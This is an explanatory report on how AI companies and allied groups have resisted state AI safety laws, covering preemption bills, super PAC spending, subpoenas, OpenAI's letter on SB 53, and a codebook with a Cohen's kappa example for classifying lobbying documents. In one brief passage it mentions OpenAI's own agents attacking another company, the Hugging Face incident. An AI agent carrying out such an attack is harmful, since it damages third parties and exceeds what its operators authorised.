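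*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post by nomadsvagabonds, recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat compliance with federal and international frameworks as a "safe harbor" from California's rules. SB 3444 later recognised the same kinds of frameworks, and would have lapsed entirely if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements, a mild form of preemption. OpenAI may well have wanted both consistent rules and protection from lawsuits.

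SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. The legislature extended the committee's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both supporting SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and became Illinois' audit law. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that legislators amended SB 315 to say that it does not give private citizens a way to sue. That is a much smaller concession than SB 3444 would have been, because people can still bring any lawsuit they could bring before.

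## How do opponents try to change who makes the rules?

Illinois legislators chose not to let private citizens sue under SB 315. A federal statute could override that choice along with the rest of the law. A company that loses in one legislature can ask a higher authority to intervene or spend money to influence who gets elected. Both tactics are ordinary in American politics, and people who want stricter AI rules use them too.

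### Three ways to stop a state law

Suppose a state has passed the hypothetical audit rule, and developers want the federal government to block it. Congress has the most power to do so. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could expressly void the audit rule. Even if the statute didn't mention audits, a judge might find that it overrides the state rule because no company could obey both laws, or because the rule interfered with Congress's goals.

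A president cannot repeal a state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, who have only the powers the Constitution and Congress have given them. Those officials can sue the state or, where Congress has left them discretion, withhold grants from it. The audit rule would stay in force unless the state gave in or a court ruled against it.

A lawsuit can end with a judge forbidding a state to enforce its audit rule, which for a developer is almost as good as repeal. But a judge can only apply existing law, so opponents must show that the rule violates the Constitution or a federal statute. They must then do the same for the next state's law, and appeals can take years.

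A lawsuit can also help change a law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's discrimination law, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the state replaced it before a court decided either case. A legislature that expects years of litigation over a law has a reason to accept a weaker one. It is unclear how much the suits influenced the change, though, because Colorado had already postponed the law once, in 2025.

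The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has tried a weaker method. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. In a policy statement, an agency tells companies how it reads the law, but courts don't have to agree. Alan Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

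### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Not all 99 senators disliked the idea. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The moratorium failed partly because it was so broad. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort against it, wanted to protect a Tennessee law, unrelated to catastrophic risk, that stops people from using AI to imitate musicians.

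*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November. President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. Butler answered that a president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. The order itself did not repeal any state laws, but a state that needs the broadband money might back down before a court confirms this.

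In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a discussion draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. It covered only laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Writing against the preemption, 203 state lawmakers predicted that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. One of them, Utah's Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports.

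The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower still. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set conditions on what their own agencies buy. In November, Trahan switched to floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and would also leave more protective state laws on developers in place. Over 18 months, the leading proposal in Congress went from blocking state AI laws for a decade to keeping the strictest ones.

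A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stronger on one point and weaker on another. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, and a state allowed 15 days but also required a yearly audit. Somebody would have to decide whether the state law was "more protective" overall. If Congress didn't settle that in the statute, companies would ask a court to.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a preemption statute, and no court has ruled on the task force's arguments or the FTC's. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A plain ban on state laws is therefore unlikely to pass. A strong federal standard will also be difficult to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and her new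 version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors. If Congress passes nothing, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1 as planned.

### The case for a single rule

A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere. It can't easily build a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state may in practice set the rule for the whole country, including for Texans, who can't vote for Illinois legislators. That is a serious argument for leaving the matter to Congress. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel as Matt Schruers of CCIA that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

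State laws can differ without conflicting. A company can obey both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting everything within 72 hours. Schruers' example of age verification is a better example of conflict, because one duty makes it harder to meet another. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small companies will stop serving some states because compliance costs too much. He said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the objective.

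CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it doesn't show how much the government would gain by preempting only the few that apply to frontier developers.

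Some opponents of state laws think the Constitution already forbids many of them. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and judges have long inferred that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unreasonably, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this doctrine the dormant commerce clause. But in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states. Since then, the doctrine has been a less promising way to challenge a state law that treats local and outside companies alike.

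The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a broader test called the "obstruction doctrine". A state law would fail if it closed off access to a national market, fragmented the rules on a subject that needs uniform ones, or hindered an established federal initiative. Cato derives the test from *Buck v. Kuykendall*, a 1925 case about a man who wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland. Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis accepted that a state may regulate the use of its roads for safety, but he found that Washington was really preventing competition, and the Court struck down the law.

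*Buck* helps the states at least as much as it helps AI developers. New York requires large developers to publish documents and report incidents, and it doesn't limit how many companies may sell models or favour local ones. That is much closer to the safety regulation that Brandeis allowed. Cato's point about uniformity fits AI better, since a model is the same product in every state. But judges would have to decide which subjects need a uniform rule, and Congress is better placed to do that. Cato presents the doctrine as a starting point for debate, and says courts have applied its principles without using the name.

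Cato also acknowledges that the doctrine would remove state laws without creating federal ones, and that where Congress has no power to act, "the result is no rule at all". Congress clearly has the power to regulate AI models sold across the country, but until it uses that power, the public would have no rule there either.

The strongest objection to preemption without a federal standard is that it entrenches the absence of rules. Opponents of an audit rule, for example, would no longer have to win an argument about audits. If the Senate had kept the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, it would probably have blocked California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, and the New York and Illinois laws that followed. Congress has passed nothing that would have taken their place. The FRONTIER Act is a fairer bargain because it combines preemption with federal duties. People who want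 uniformity rather than an absence of rules should be able to name the federal duties they would accept in return.

### Who pays for the elections

Members of Congress will decide most of these rules, so both sides have spent heavily on their elections. Companies also pay lobbyists, but report that spending separately. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake used an enormous fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties.

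Leading the Future adopted the same approach. It started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and backing from Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). It passes money to two other super PACs, which buy the advertisements. Think Big covers Democratic races and American Mission covers Republican ones. Leading the Future also has a non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

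Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future (2026) reported that it started 2026 with $39.3 million, took in $25.2 million and spent $13.4 million in the first quarter, and ended the quarter with $51.1 million. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had by then given the committee $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman had given $12.5 million each. Together, the four supplied $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised.

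In April, however, the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to affiliates that don't disclose their donors, and some may never have arrived, since NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the $140 million as "committed".

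| Network | What it wants | Known backers | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $80.8 million by its super PACs | $37.3 million for or against candidates; at least $54 million by a wider count |
| Meta's committees | Less state regulation of AI | Meta | At least $65 million | $1.9 million before the last weeks of the campaign |
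| Public First | Stronger safeguards, and no broad preemption | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, undisclosed donors | About $80 million by its non-profit arm | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Guardrails Alliance | The defeat of candidates whom Leading the Future supports | Technology workers | $11.7 million | $1.2 million against those candidates by mid-October |

The first two figures for Leading the Future are from Citation Needed, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $54 million figure from NDTV Profit presumably includes things like staff, polling and general advertising.

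Meta spent little of its political money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists small sums for state races in Texas and Illinois, and two dormant committees, one with $45 million and one for California with $20 million. The larger committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, exists partly to counter state AI regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). A dormant fund can still influence legislators who know about it, but there is no spending to study.

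Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic first gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, and its total had reached at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Half of all the money the organisation raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

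Sledge reports that Anthropic barred spending its money on elections. That condition restricts less than it appears to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for staff and policy work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Another $30 million of Public First Action's funding came from undisclosed sources, so voters can't fully trace the money on either side.

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, criticises both camps. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and individuals that gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry. The Center argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters, whichever policy the donors want.

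### Advertisements that leave out AI

One of Leading the Future's first two advertisements, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for Congress in Texas. It called him a "Trump Conservative" who backed American technology investment "so we can defeat China", but didn't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that other AI-funded advertisements in the state didn't mention it either.

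Public opinion is the most likely reason. Gold reports that in a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. An advertisement promising to loosen those rules would probably lose votes. An advertisement also doesn't have to change anyone's mind about AI to be useful to the people who paid for it. If it helps Gober win, he will know who helped him and what they want, and other candidates will see that the money is available.

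When Leading the Future (2025) announced the advertisements, it said it supported candidates who would pursue a "consistent national regulatory framework". But a voter who sees only the advertisements won't learn that, so a win for such a candidate is poor evidence that voters wanted fewer AI rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The other December advertisement did discuss regulation. It attacked Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. It accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" whose rules would "crush innovation" and lead to job losses in the state. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a crypto exchange, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found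 that claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people connected with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had funded effective altruist groups before his arrest.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race accounted for more than 40 per cent of the two networks' total spending on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June and blamed his loss on AI "oligarchs".

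Money alone can't explain his defeat, because Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. He might have done better without the attacks or worse without the support, but nobody can know. The industry didn't gain an ally either, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The RAISE Act had become law before the primary.

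The campaign may still have served as a warning. A state legislator who saw a colleague face $8 million in attacks might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and no public record would show the decision. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said this kind of fear made him start donating to candidates who take AI risks seriously. His reaction suggests the warning also backfired. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections.

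### What the November results can show

The industry's network, Leading the Future, appears to have done much better than Public First in the November 2026 congressional elections. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Officials had not yet called two of Leading the Future's races at the time of the count.

A political group can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election in safe seats.

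The network lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Two super PACs in or linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. American Mission also lost in Montana, where it had spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint.

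The money may still have had an effect in these defeats, because Graham might have lost by more without it. Democrats won across the country, and in a tally of the closest races cited by Stan, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In those races, party probably mattered more than a candidate's views on AI. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law. Both are Democrats who won in a very good year for their party.

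Money may have mattered more in the primaries, when many voters don't know the candidates. In a safe district, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries for that reason, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In Illinois, for example, it spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean defeat several left-wing Democrats, as Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports. The money may have helped her win, but she might have won without it.

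Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee donors the policy they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. It spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, concludes that members of Congress will fear their voters more than the industry's money. But the poll is better evidence of general distrust than of support for a particular safety law, since someone who objects to a data centre nearby may have no opinion about incident reports or audits.

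The network can also succeed without winning many elections, since blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the vote that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators can block most bills, and access to a few wavering senators could help the network more than a dozen safe seats in the House. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted before the election that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office". Congress has not yet held the votes that could test his prediction.

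### Greg Brockman's donation

According to Reuters, OpenAI said in a blog post that the Brockmans gave their $25 million in a personal capacity. FEC records are consistent with this, since they list the couple as the donors and OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer.

The company's statement doesn't settle whether the donation served its interests. Brockman is OpenAI's president and signed the White House accord on its behalf. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. These connections make it reasonable to ask how separate the group was from the company, but they don't show that OpenAI directed the gift. Some OpenAI employees evidently thought Brockman's political spending affected the company, because they objected strongly enough that he dropped a planned second donation of $25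 million.

Brockman, who donated to Leading the Future, wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". The group says it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", so its position could be compatible with OpenAI's own calls for federal regulation. But the candidates it supported include Andy Barr of Kentucky, who wants Congress to stop states from passing or enforcing AI rules, and two others who campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation. Whether Brockman's donation is consistent with OpenAI's calls depends on what those candidates would put in place of the state laws.

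In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Ron Conway, a Democratic donor who had also given to Leading the Future, regretted his contribution, according to a spokesman.

### Subpoenas to non-profit groups

OpenAI has also used legal demands against groups that campaign for AI rules. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing it over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony) to several non-profits that had criticised it.

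One recipient was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. That October, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about the bill, including those to legislators. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

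Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups and whether Musk was involved. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about money. If a rival had secretly paid an organisation to intervene in the case, OpenAI would have had good reason to ask. The explanation accounts less well for why the company needed messages about a California safety bill, which had no obvious connection with a dispute over its corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the affair didn't seem great.

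Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a group with a handful of staff can't easily spare. OpenAI's subpoenas may therefore discourage other small groups from joining a case against a large developer, whatever its reason for sending them. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI meant to silence anyone, and Encode went on campaigning until Newsom signed the bill.

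## How can resistance be told apart from honest disagreement?

A reader can work out from a document what a company or its ally asked for, and what would have happened to the safety requirement if officials had agreed. Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI demanded Encode's messages about SB 53, and they usually can't tell why a company wrote a letter about a safety bill. Even knowing the motive wouldn't settle whether an act was resistance, because resistance can be honest.

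### Questions to ask about a document

It helps to split the document into separate requests, because one letter may contain both a sensible correction and a clause that would leave the law with no effect. For each request, record what the author disputes. With the invented audit rule, it might be:

- the risk: no AI model could cause a disaster
- the remedy: auditors can't detect the dangers that matter
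- the timing: audits should wait until there is an accepted method
- the authority: Congress should decide, not a state

Another test is whether those who oppose a requirement offer a binding alternative. A company that opposes private auditors but would accept inspections by the attorney general still wants a legal duty, while one that offers to publish a summary it could stop publishing at any time does not.

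The next step is to check the factual claims, starting by comparing them with the version of the bill that was current when the document was written. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists several parts of SB 1047 that opponents described wrongly, including the "kill switch" requirement and the range of developers covered. Such mistakes don't prove that anyone lied, since bills are long and change often. But an objection to something that isn't in a bill gives legislators no reason to amend it.

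It also matters whether the author backs the alternative once somebody proposes it. A company can praise a future federal standard without committing to anything until there is a federal bill to support or oppose. Another test is whether the document matches what the author says to other audiences. A company is contradicting itself if it tells a state to wait for Congress while telling Congress to do nothing. The dates of the statements matter too, because a company that changes its position after a serious incident may just have learned something.

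| What the author does | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Disputes that the risk exists or is serious, and concludes that no rule is needed | Denial |
| Accepts the risk, but asks for a later date, a weaker duty or a voluntary substitute | Delay |
| Asks for an exemption, a ban on state rules or some other arrangement that would stop the duty from working, with no equally binding duty in its place | Entrenchment |
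| Asks for a specific change, keeps a binding duty that protects people about as well, and supports the bill once it includes the change | Constructive amendment |
| Prefers a binding alternative that nobody has proposed yet, or makes a request too vague to apply | Open |

Some documents are easy to classify. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill. The Chamber accepted that government has a role in reducing AI's risks, but it disputed the timing and the state's authority, calling the bill's requirements "premature" and saying they would duplicate federal efforts. Because a veto would leave no binding duty in place, this was a request for delay, even if the Chamber was right about the bill.

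Other documents need several labels. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, told legislators in a joint letter that they would oppose SB 53 unless it was changed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces much of the letter.

The groups wanted the bill to clarify that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unconnected company has substantially modified it. This looks like a constructive amendment, since the developer would keep every duty for its own version. The groups also objected to making companies justify the passages they black out of published safety documents. Without a justification, readers couldn't tell whether a company was hiding a trade secret or an embarrassing test result, so dropping the requirement would weaken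 the duty to publish, and the request counts as delay.

The trade groups' remaining big request was for the bill to cover small companies that build powerful models, as well as companies with revenue above $500 million. They correctly quoted Newsom's expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Taken literally, the change would have strengthened the bill, but it would also have given startups a reason to oppose it. The letter doesn't show whether the trade groups would have supported the wider version, so it's unclear whether this request was resistance or honest disagreement.

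The trade groups used another quotation from the experts less fairly. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the groups wrote that the experts had warned against this level of disclosure. But the passage they quoted is about releasing details of specific vulnerabilities too widely. The summaries are confidential, and the bill exempts them from California's public records law.

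### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom about state rules for frontier developers. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never mentions SB 53, although the legislature was considering the bill at the time. That version would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, from 2030, undergo independent audits.

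| What Lehane asked for or claimed | What it disputes | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| A developer should count as complying with California's rules if it signs a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice | Authority | The Code is voluntary, but it is a way to comply with a binding EU law |
| It should also count as complying if it has a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency | Authority | OpenAI's own agreement was voluntary, and Lehane did not specify what such an agreement must contain |
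| California should exempt smaller developers from rules that larger ones can bear more easily | Remedy | SB 53 already had a revenue threshold for large developers, then $100 million |
| The Code's requirements resemble many of those under discussion in California | Remedy | True of safety plans and incident reports, but the Code requires less publication |
| Federal and international bodies can do testing that a state "simply cannot do" | Authority | Plausible, but SB 53 did not ask the state to test models |
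| Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws and will gain if American rivals must | Remedy | A forecast that nobody could check at the time |

Lehane doesn't deny the risk or ask California to wait. The request to exempt small developers would have changed little, because the bill already placed few requirements on them. Whether this is resistance or honest disagreement therefore depends on the proposal about compliance.

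OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. If California had accepted the proposal, OpenAI would have met the state's requirements on the first day without publishing anything for California. If OpenAI later failed to report an incident, the state would probably have had no reporting requirement of its own to enforce. CAISI couldn't have enforced reporting either, because it tests models but doesn't regulate companies, and OpenAI could leave the arrangement.

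The European option is stronger because the Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act. But a company can sign the Code without following it. Lehane also wanted California to accept either option, so a developer could have chosen the federal agreement and ignored the Code. The request fits entrenchment best because it would have left California with a safety law that the largest developers could satisfy with a voluntary agreement.

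California's SB 53 offers a way to avoid duplication without this problem. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for state rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the substitute must be at least as strict and must be intended to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. If Lehane had asked for that, his request would have been a constructive amendment. Anthropic, too, told legislators that it preferred federal rules, but it supported SB 53 because AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement.

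Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thinks OpenAI was trying to weaken the bill. He argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other big developers from the bill's main requirements, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). When Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53, Calvin said this was deeply at odds with what he had seen.

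OpenAI describes the letter as an attempt to make different rules fit together. In its own summary, published the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It cited about 1,000 bills in state legislatures, though most AI bills have nothing to do with frontier safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon denied that the company had opposed SB 53 and said it had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards".

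Kwon has a point, because Lehane did not ask for a veto or for the bill's defeat. Calvin is right about what the proposal would have done if California had adopted it as written. They disagree over the word "oppose", which is a good reason to classify what Lehane asked for instead.

Lehane didn't define a "parallel" framework or a "safety-oriented" agreement, and he offered to discuss the idea with Newsom's staff. Perhaps he would have accepted an equally strict test, in which case the letter was a clumsy first offer. Records of the later discussions could clarify his position, which is unclear from the letter alone.

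OpenAI's later positions are of limited help in telling whether its earlier opposition was resistance or honest disagreement. Earlier in 2025 it had proposed a voluntary partnership to the White House, so the federal alternative it favoured around the time of the letter was not binding. By July 2026, Lehane wanted states to align on safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, but still warned about a patchwork of state laws (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training because the law's reporting rules had not covered the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

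Then, on September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements. He endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. He didn't endorse a specific bill in Congress, but he expected to support one that raised safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, though it did so only after Newsom signed the bill, as The Next Web reports.

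In September 2026, OpenAI backs binding rules of the kind it seemed to want California to waive in August 2025. That counts in its favour, but its own agents attacked another company between those dates, and Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's support now is weak evidence of what it would have accepted then, so the letter should keep its label and the later requests should be labelled separately.

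OpenAI's August 2026 request to add a duty to SB 53 also shows why it is useful to leave motive out of the coding. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the extra costs could protect OpenAI from newer competitors if the rules came to cover them, but that the safeguards may also be necessary. A coder doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because asking for an additional duty is not resistance to the law.

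### Two coders and a codebook

Someone who distrusts OpenAI may read its letter more harshly than someone who works there. To limit this bias, researchers write a *codebook*, a set of rules for assigning documents or passages to categories. It should include a definition and a clear example of each category, along with rules for borderline cases. A rule for Lehane's proposal might be: "If a company could satisfy the law by joining a voluntary scheme, code the request as entrenchment, unless the scheme must be at least as strict as the law."

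Two people then code the same documents independently. Hiding the author's name where possible helps keep a coder who is angry about the subpoenas from judging the letter more harshly. Having a second person check the first one's answers, as Pi and colleagues did with their 43 disputes, is quicker but gives weaker evidence, because the checker may be inclined to agree.

Coders usually begin with a trial batch, compare their answers and rewrite the rules that confused them. They should then measure their agreement on new documents, because they have already discussed the ones in the trial batch.

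Suppose two coders sort 100 letters by their main request, and each labels 60 as delay, 30 as constructive amendment and 10 as entrenchment. Their answers might compare like this:

| | Second coder: delay | Second coder: amendment | Second coder: entrenchment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: delay** | 52 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
| **First coder: amendment** | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| **First coder: entrenchment** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
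| **Total** | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 52 + 22 + 6 = 80 letters. But they would agree on many letters even without reading them. If each assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would choose delay for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the letters, amendment for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent and entrenchment for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.46.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

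kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders achieved about 63 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. That counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale from 1977, although the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary.

The correction matters most when one category is very common. If each coder had labelled 90 letters as delay and 5 as each of the other categories, and they had again agreed on 80, expected agreement would be 0.815 and kappa about −0.08, slightly worse than chance. The 80 agreements would all be on letters that both coders called delay, and they would never have agreed on an example of entrenchment. Readers given only the 80 per cent figure would not see this.

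In the table above, 12 of the 20 disagreements are between delay and constructive amendment, so the rule separating those two needs refining. But kappa can't detect a mistake that both coders share. If they both think every request from a technology company is cynical, they will agree very well and still be wrong. Researchers should therefore publish the codebook and the documents, so that someone with different sympathies can repeat the coding. For a letter like Lehane's, they should also report the disagreement, not just the final label.

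### Common mistakes

Treating every objection as resistance is a mistake. The trade groups' point about modified models and their complaint about justifying redactions are both criticisms of SB 53, but only acting on the complaint about redactions would clearly weaken it. A researcher who counts critical sentences will miss this difference and measure how much people commented instead.

Another mistake is to choose only damning documents. The letters that critics share are likely to be the worst ones, and Goldman reports that a former AI policy researcher shared OpenAI's letter on X while negotiations over SB 53 continued. OpenAI would seem firmly opposed to state safety laws to someone who read only that letter, and strongly in favor of them to someone who read only the September 2026 post. Researchers should decide which documents to include before reading them. They could, for example,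 include every letter the committee received about SB 53, even letters of support.

It is also wrong to attribute a trade association's view to each of its members. The three trade groups wanted SB 53 to cover small developers of powerful models, OpenAI wanted small developers exempt, and Anthropic supported the bill. An association may adopt a compromise or follow the few members that care most, so its letter should count as a member's view only if that member signed or repeated it.

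Coders should also distinguish a company's actions from those of the people who run it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts OpenAI's praise for state laws with a super PAC that wants them preempted and is partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A coder should record that donation under Brockman's name, not OpenAI's.

Finally, silence doesn't show that someone agrees or has no view. The Assembly committee's summary of who supported and opposed SB 53 doesn't mention OpenAI, but the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. Calvin held back much of his criticism of OpenAI until Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want his fight with the company to distract from it.

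Silence about one clause of a bill is more informative when it comes from someone who has endorsed the whole bill, as OpenAI did with SB 3444 in Illinois, because an endorsement normally covers a bill's main feature.

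## What do lobbying disclosures reveal?

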